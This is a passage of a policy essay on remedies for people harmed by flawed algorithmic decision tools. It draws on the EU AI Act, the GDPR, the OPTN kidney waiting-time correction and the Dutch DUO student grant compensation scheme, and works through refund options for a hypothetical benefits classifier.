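The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate provisions for a person affected by a decision and for people who want to report a breach. Under Article 86, a person affected by a decision based on certain high-risk systems may ask the organisation that used the system for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and she must believe it has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. The high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits, so it would probably cover the office's classifier.

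Each of the 600 could therefore ask why she lost her money, but the 9,400 could not, because no decision went against them. Even the 600 have no clear right to learn the error rates for A and B, since an explanation of one decision need not include them. Under Article 85, anyone with reason to believe that someone has broken the Act may complain to the national authority that supervises it. The authority can investigate, but Article 85 does not entitle the complainant to compensation.

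Under the 2024 text, Articles 85 and 86 apply from 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers have since moved to postpone until December 2027 the main duties for high-risk systems, such as recruitment and benefits tools. The two articles are in a different part of the Act from these duties. But the rules that define a high-risk system are in the part affected by the postponement, so an office might argue that nobody can yet demand an explanation.

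Claimants may not need to wait, because the General Data Protection Regulation already gives people a right to information about fully automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation she could understand of how the system had used her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. It suggested that she could be told how different data would have changed the result. But a decision may not count as fully automated if a caseworker has genuinely reviewed the flag.

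The EU's Representative Actions Directive also lets approved organisations, such as consumer associations, sue on behalf of many people, and the AI Act is among the laws they can enforce this way. An organisation seeking an order to stop a practice does not have to prove that any individual suffered a loss. If it seeks compensation, the money is for consumers who were harmed. The directive therefore distinguishes fairly clearly between protecting people exposed to a practice and compensating those it harmed. But it concerns businesses and their consumers, so it would suit borrowers whom a bank's system misjudged better than people claiming state benefits.

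### Wrong predictions without a protected group

Non-discrimination law in Europe mostly protects people against disadvantages connected with characteristics such as sex, ethnicity or religion. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, warns that most such laws do not apply when an AI system sorts people into new classes unrelated to these characteristics. Most of these laws would therefore not cover the midnight claimants, whom a classifier wrongly flagged more often because they filed late at night from old phones.

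*Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2022) treats incorrect predictions as a separate kind of unfairness. Its example is an electricity company that demands a €1,000 deposit from people who drive a certain car, live in a certain postcode and were born between 1981 and 1987. About 5% of these customers disappear without paying, leaving an average debt of €1,000 each. The prediction is right about the group, but Alice, a member of the group who has never missed a payment, must pay the deposit too. If the group has the same ethnic make-up and share of women as the whole country, she cannot easily complain of ethnic or gender discrimination.

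The two kinds of unfairness overlap in practice. Developers have less data about minorities, so systems may make wrong predictions about them more often. Alice would have a better case if the system made more mistakes about her ethnic group, even though her deposit and payment record were the same. The European Convention on Human Rights might cover some of the new classes, because its list of protected grounds ends with "other status". The lists in the EU's equality directives are narrower.

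This gap matters less to a misclassified benefits claimant, who can usually appeal against the decision itself. Alice is not entitled to an electricity contract without a deposit, so, like a wrongly rejected job applicant, she may depend on discrimination law for a remedy even though her real complaint is that the company was wrong about her.

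## Redress schemes and how they divided what was owed

An organisation can also provide redress before a court orders it to. Two have recently done so on a large scale, in each case after a scoring tool had disadvantaged one group for years. In the United States, the body that runs the transplant waiting list gave black kidney patients credit for waiting time they had lost. In the Netherlands, the government is repaying students whom it penalised for grant fraud and has also offered them damages.

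The American tool was an equation that researchers had fitted to patients' data, and the Dutch one was a risk profile that officials had put together by hand, so neither was a modern learned model. Both cases are easier than that of the benefits office's classifier, because people could later read the rule and see what it did. But both organisations still had to decide how much to do for everyone the tool had disadvantaged and how much for those who had lost something.

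### A race term in a kidney equation

Kidneys remove a waste product called creatinine from the blood. Doctors can estimate how well a patient's kidneys work with an equation that uses her creatinine level, age and sex. For years, some versions of the equation also had a term for race. The term gave black patients a higher estimate than other patients with the same creatinine level, age and sex, so their kidneys looked healthier (Lyden, Miller and colleagues, *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications*, 2024).

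They lost time as a result. According to CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado's medical campus, a patient who is not yet on dialysis earns priority on the waiting list only when her estimate falls below 20. Suppose the race term raised estimates by 16%, and a black woman's estimate without it was falling by two points a year. When that estimate reached 20, her estimate with the race term would still have been 23.2, and it would have taken about 17 more months to reach 20. A white woman with identical test results would have been that far ahead of her in the queue. According to Boston Medical Center, the equations also delayed black patients' referrals to kidney specialists.

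On 27 July 2022, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the list, banned equations with a race term. This corrected future calculations for everybody, but a woman already on the list kept her late starting date.

Helping her required a second policy. According to OPTN's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations*, hospitals had until 3 January 2024 to review their entire waiting lists, find the black candidates whose waiting time had started late because of the old equation, and request an earlier starting date for each. They also had to notify every kidney candidate before and after the review. An earlier version of the proposal had made participation voluntary for hospitals, so a patient's redress would have depended on where she was registered.

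To get a patient extra time, the hospital needed a document, such as an old laboratory result, showing that she would have qualified sooner without the race term. Her race alone was not enough. This requirement settles the question of causation that members of group A find so hard, because the calculations with and without the race term are otherwise identical, and any time she gains is therefore time she lost because the equation treated her as black.

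### What the extra waiting time achieved

Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues published a study of the policy in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in March 2026. It covered 181,314 kidney candidates (HealthDay, 2026), of whom 56,344 were black (BlackDoctor, *Correcting Race-Based Kidney Equations Led to More Kidney Transplants for Black Candidates*). The researchers followed transplant rates from January 2022 to June 2025 and used an interrupted time series, a before-and-after comparison that allows for existing trends, to look for a change after the policy began in January 2023.

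By June 2025, 21,119 black candidates had received extra waiting time. The median gain was 1.7 years, a large gain given that the wait for a kidney averages three to five years (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Black candidates received 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings after the change. epocrates' *Race-neutral kidney function policy boosts transplant access for Black patients* (2026) describes the increase as short-term. One would expect this from a single correction, because the patients who move up the list get kidneys and leave it.

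A before-and-after study cannot rule out other causes. A cause that raised transplant rates for everyone in early 2023 seems unlikely, because Particle News' *OPTN Lookback to Fix Race-Based Kidney Test Boosted Black Transplants* reports no significant change for other candidates. It is harder to exclude a cause that affected mainly black patients, such as the ban on race terms, which came only five months before the backdating policy.

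Waiting time also differs from money because it is valuable only in comparison with other people's. A candidate who gains 1.7 years moves ahead of others who have done nothing wrong, and each kidney can go to only one of them. ConsultantLive reports one commentator's view that the policy did not take transplants away from patients of other races, but the result is compatible with a small loss. The study included more than twice as many other candidates as black candidates, so even if every extra kidney had come from the others, their transplant rate would have fallen by only about 2.4 per 1,000. A drop of that size might be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. If it did happen, the other candidates would have a weak complaint, because the race term had helped give them the places they lost.

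### Patients without old records

The 21,119 are about 37% of the black candidates in the study. A separate analysis of the policy's first year, which CU Anschutz describes, found that 32% of black candidates' listings received extra time. Not all of the other candidates had lost waiting time. For example, the race term took no time from a patient who was already on dialysis before her estimate would have fallen below 20.

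But some patients probably lost time and could not prove it. Particle News cites late diagnosis and differences in hospitals' ability to retrieve old laboratory data. A woman who rarely saw a doctor may have no test results from the relevant years. A scheme that depends on documents therefore works best for people who had regular care, who may not be the ones who lost most.

Hospitals also decided for themselves where to look. In 2025, an OPTN committee proposed that each hospital write down which sources it would search, such as its own records, outside laboratories and dialysis centres. The committee considered a standard list of sources but thought it would be too prescriptive (Poff, 2025, *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements*). Two patients with the same medical history could therefore still get different results. The committee also wanted hospitals to tell every candidate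 whether they had found supporting documents, which the continuing rules did not explicitly require. This would give patients who gained nothing an explanation.

Eligibility depends on the race recorded on the waiting list, and hospitals do not assess candidates registered as white, although the relevant fact is which equation a laboratory used. If a laboratory applied the race term to a woman of mixed background and her hospital later registered her as white, the policy would miss her. It also offers nothing to patients who died waiting before 2023 or who never reached the list. The commentator in ConsultantLive regards getting onto the list as the remaining obstacle for black patients and others.

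### How Dutch officials chose students to visit

Dutch students who live away from their parents receive a larger grant than those who live at home. The difference is now about €2,300 a year, according to Cursor's *Compensation for students DUO discriminated against*. Some students claim the larger grant while secretly living at home. Dienst Uitvoering Onderwijs (DUO), the agency that pays the grants, used a risk profile to find them.

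*Brief van de minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2024), a letter to parliament from education minister Eppo Bruins, describes how DUO checked students who received the larger grant in four steps. A computer scored each student on age, type of education and distance from the parents' home, and sorted the students into six risk categories. DUO's staff went through the list and chose whom to visit. An outside firm visited the student's address or questioned the neighbours. DUO then read the firm's report and decided whether to reclaim money, usually with a fine.

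The officials who built the profile relied largely on experience and common sense, according to *Verzendversie Kamerbrief schadeafhandeling CUB* (2026), a set of internal notes from the Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap. Random checks from 2014 and 2017 later showed that age and level of education did not predict misuse well enough to justify using them. How far students lived from their parents had some predictive value, but only at certain distances and only among students in higher education. Vocational students at the lowest levels and students living near their parents were more likely to have a non-European migration background, so the profile singled out that group even though migration background was not one of its criteria.

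The computer rated students with this background as high-risk twice as often as students of Dutch origin. The staff then selected them for a home visit six times as often. Investigators found no sign that individual officials had done so deliberately. DUO's instructions exempted student houses from visits, which may partly explain the difference. These ratios compare selection rates, not error rates. But two of the three indicators had so little predictive value that DUO had no good reason for much of the difference.

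Journalists reported the pattern in June 2023, and the minister immediately stopped the risk-based checks. In March 2024, the government accepted that the checks had been indirect discrimination, which occurs when a rule that does not mention a group disadvantages it without sufficient justification.

### Refunds whether or not the student had cheated

In November 2024, Bruins announced that DUO would reverse every fine and reclaimed grant that had resulted from risk-based checks since 2012. About 10,000 students were to get their money back, at a cost of just over €47 million, or roughly €4,700 each on average. DUO would need another €14 million to carry out the work. Students did not have to apply, and they qualified regardless of their background.

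The reasoning was legal. A court in Overijssel had just ruled that DUO could not use evidence from a home visit if it had selected the student through a discriminatory process. DUO usually had no other evidence, and it could no longer find out where a student had lived in 2015. Bruins expected to lose about 80 pending cases for the same reason, and thought that students with closed cases could demand to have them reopened. Undoing all the decisions at once would be quicker and cheaper.

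Bruins accepted that some of the money would go to students who had deliberately broken the rules, and called this socially undesirable. These students are included because the Dutch government is refunding students it checked unlawfully, whether or not they cheated. The benefits office, by contrast, would refund a claimant because it was wrong about her.

### Flat payments and individual assessment

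Refunds did not cover the other effects of a penalty, such as debts or distress. In a letter of 2 April, *Brief van de minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap, 2026), education minister Rianne Letschert accepts that the state is liable for these as well. She divides the students into three groups.

| | Number | Offer |
|---|---|---|
| Visited and penalised | About 10,000 | €2,000 plus interest, or an individual assessment |
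| Visited but not penalised | About 12,000 | €500 |
| Visited in trials from 2009 to 2012 | Up to 4,000 | One of the above, if they come forward |

Students whom inspectors visited but who were not penalised receive €500 for non-material harm. They cannot ask for an individual assessment, because the ministry assumes that the visit had no further consequences. These are roughly the students whom the profile misclassified, since it marked them as likely cheats but the inspectors' findings led to no penalty. The larger payment goes to a group that includes some students whom the profile classified correctly.

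A penalised student who wants more than €2,000 can ask DUO to assess her losses individually. She then has to prove them, and she gives up the flat offer for good, even if the assessment produces a smaller sum. Suppose she lost €6,000 because she had to interrupt her studies, and would receive nothing if she failed to prove it. Leaving interest aside, an assessment is worth more on average than the flat offer only if her chance of success is above one in three. A student with a large loss and poor records may sensibly take the €2,000 and give up the rest of her claim. The government has set aside €4 million for independent legal advice, partly to make sure that students understand this choice.

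Flat payments are meant to reduce administrative work, but administration can still be expensive. The ministry expects the damages scheme to cost €80 million. About half of that is for implementation, which comes to around €1,500 for each of the 26,000 students who might qualify. If all of them took the flat offer, the payments would total €29.5 million before interest. Assessing every student individually would presumably have cost far more.

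Boomsma, a member of parliament, asked the government in *Motie van het lid Boomsma* (2026) to offer damages only to people it had wrongly accused, arguing that it is unjust to reward fraud. Letschert replied in the debate that nobody knows who really cheated and that the checks had violated the privacy of those who did, too (Tweede Kamer, *Hoger onderwijs, studiefinanciering en DUO*, 2026). The lower house rejected the motion, according to its voting record (Tweede Kamer, 2026).

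Letschert's two replies support different sums. The invasion of privacy was the same for every student who received a visit, and the government values it at €500 for those it did not penalise. So a student who had cheated seems to have a claim to €500 for the visit, but hardly to the other €1,500, which compensates for the consequences of a penalty he deserved. The argument for paying him the full €2,000 has to be that DUO cannot tell him apart from an honest student. This is Nickel's administrative argument for broad rules, and it is reasonable here. The individual assessment may take a student's past conduct into account, which gives a student who cheated another reason to accept the flat sum.

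Some students will still miss out. DUO has no accurate list of the students it visited during the trials, so those students have to come forward themselves. *Stand van de Uitvoering* (2026), a June progress report from the Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap, adds that contact details for some former students are missing or out of date. DUO began the refunds in September 2025 with the simplest cases and hopes to finish paying damages in 2030, up to 21 years after the first visits. The Dutch scheme does not pay students just for being rated high-risk by the profile, so those whom nobody visited will receive no money.

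A student may receive €2,000 without ever learning why somebody at DUO picked her name from the list. The ministry sent a personal apology to about 5,000 students whose data it could still use, and 83 of them attended meetings with officials. In April 2026, another member of parliament, Ergin, asked the government to let students see every document related to their case. Letschert considered this unnecessary because students can already request their files, and the house voted it down.

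### Why one scheme demanded proof and the other did not

| | Kidney waiting list | Dutch student grants |
|---|---|---|
| Who qualified | Black candidates whom the equation had held back | Students visited after risk-based selection, whatever their background |
| What they had to prove | An earlier qualifying test result | Nothing for a refund or flat payment; their losses for an individual assessment |
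| What they were given | An earlier starting date | A refund and €2,000 if penalised, €500 if only visited |
| Who was missed | Patients with no old records and those never listed | Students whom DUO cannot reach or does not know about |
| Who bore the cost | Hospitals, and perhaps other patients | Taxpayers |

A scheme is over-inclusive if it gives something to people who have no claim, and under-inclusive if it leaves out people who do. Requiring stricter proof usually reduces the first problem and worsens the second. The kidney policy gives little to people who weren't harmed, but it leaves out some who lost years of waiting time. The Dutch scheme reaches nearly everyone DUO penalised, including an unknown number who had cheated.

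Each choice suits what the scheme hands out. Paying €2,000 to a student who isn't owed it costs taxpayers little, but crediting a patient with two years of waiting time they never lost may keep someone sicker from getting a kidney. The evidence also differed, since a hospital could repeat a calculation from an old blood test but DUO could not repeat a home visit.

Neither scheme made those at fault bear the cost. Hospitals had to search for records, although many had only followed national guidelines. The Dutch refunds come out of money left over from reintroducing a general student grant. Both schemes may make up for the losses, but they give the people who design such tools little financial reason to take more care.

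### Spreading the benefits office's money, or concentrating it

The benefits office wrongly flagged 600 honest claimants in group A and 200 in group B, and each lost €3,000. One way to make amends is to treat the €1.2 million lost through the 400 excess errors as a debt to group A, and divide it equally among the 10,000 honest claimants exposed to the higher error rate. Each would receive €120. The 9,400 who had lost nothing would get €1,128,000, or 94% of the money. Each person wrongly flagged in group A would still be €2,880 short, and the 200 in group B would receive nothing.

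This is more over-inclusive and more under-inclusive than either of the real schemes. It is also unnecessary, since the office can identify the 600.

The office could instead pay €3,000 to everyone it misclassified in either group. This would cost €2.4 million, twice as much, and restore what each of the 800 lost. But the classifier would be unchanged, so in the next run an honest claimant in A would again be three times as likely to be flagged as one in B.

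A duty to refund everyone could even widen the gap, because it gives the office a reason to reduce the total number of errors but not the difference between the groups. Suppose a supplier offers a model that wrongly flags 650 people in A and 50 in B. Switching to it would save the office €300,000 in refunds but raise the error rate in A to 13 times the rate in B. Full refunds therefore do not meet group A's demand for a smaller gap.

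Refunding €3,000 may also be too little for some of the 800. Suppose 760 of them paid €100 in late fees, and the other 40 lost their homes, which cost them €10,000 each. As in the Dutch scheme, assessing people individually costs far more to run than making a flat payment. Suppose each assessment costs €1,500.

| For losses beyond the refund | Payments | Cost of assessments | Result for the 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
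| €500 for everyone | €400,000 | None | €9,500 short each |
| Assessment for everyone | €476,000 | €1.2 million | Paid in full |
| A choice between the two | €780,000 | €60,000 | Paid in full |

If people can choose between €500 and an assessment, the office gives the 760 a total of €304,000 more than they lost, but avoiding this would cost €1.14 million. The choice works only if the 40 can prove their losses. Unlike the Dutch government, the office could let them keep the €500 if they fail. More people with small losses might then ask for an assessment, but nobody would have to give up a guaranteed payment to claim a larger one.

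### Repairs that make things worse

The office can close the gap in several ways, and some of them help nobody in group A. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell argued that many technical fairness methods only shrink differences between groups, often by making the system worse for the group it had served better, or even for everyone. Philosophers call this levelling down. OPTN could have levelled down by applying the race term's increase to every patient, which would have treated all races alike and delayed everyone.

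Each row below shows the next run of the benefits office's classifier after a different change, with the same number of honest claimants as before.

| Change | Wrongly flagged in A | Wrongly flagged in B | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 200 | €2.4 million |
| Raise B's rate to 6% | 600 | 600 | €3.6 million |
| Bring both rates to 4% | 400 | 400 | €2.4 million |
| Use the model with rates of 3% and 2.5% | 300 | 250 | €1.65 million |
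| Lower A's rate to 2% | 200 | 200 | €1.2 million |

An auditor who looked only at the gap would approve the second row and object to the fourth, even though the fourth spares 300 people in A and the second spares none. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell would rather level up, by setting a minimum standard that a system must meet for every group. If the office required a false positive rate of no more than 3%, the fourth row would pass and the second would fail for both groups. The last row would be better still, but perhaps no available model can achieve it.

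None of these changes gives anything back to the 800 people who lost money in the last run. Similarly, the ban on race terms removed the cause of the disparity in July 2022, but patients on the list regained no waiting time until hospitals began correcting individual records the following year.

Fixing the selection process can also take longer than repaying students. Since June 2023, DUO has chosen whom to check at random, so each student with the larger grant has the same chance of a visit. The Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap wants to return to some form of risk-based selection, which it considers more effective, but says it lacks enough clean data from past checks to validate a new model. Most of the old data come from students whom the discriminatory process selected. The House has asked for an outside review of any new procedure before DUO uses it.

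### Refunds and repair together

| | Paid for the last run | Each misclassified person in A is short by | Each misclassified person in B is short by | Loss in the next run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €120 for each honest claimant in A | €1.2 million | €2,880 | €3,000 | €2.4 million |
| Refunds for all 800 | €2.4 million | Nothing | Nothing | €2.4 million |
| The 3% and 2.5% model alone | Nothing | €3,000 | €3,000 | €1.65 million |
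| Refunds and the new model | €2.4 million | Nothing | Nothing | €1.65 million |

With the combination, the 800 get their money back and the honest claimants in A face half the risk they did before. The two parts do not overlap, because the refunds compensate for errors in the last run and the new model lowers the risk in the next. If the office also has to refund future errors, the new model saves it €750,000 per run, which may well cover the cost of switching.

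The 9,400 receive no money, but they get the safer system and can still ask for an explanation. Paying each of them even a token €20 would cost €188,000, not including the cost of checking addresses.

Honest claimants in group B have reason to object, since the new model wrongly flags 50 more of them. The office can answer that the model spares 300 people in A, but it could also help B by having a caseworker phone each flagged claimant before stopping any payment. If the calls caught half of the wrong flags, 150 honest people in A and 125 in B would lose money in the next run, so both groups would be better off than they are now. The losses would fall to €825,000, and the office would have fewer people to repay.
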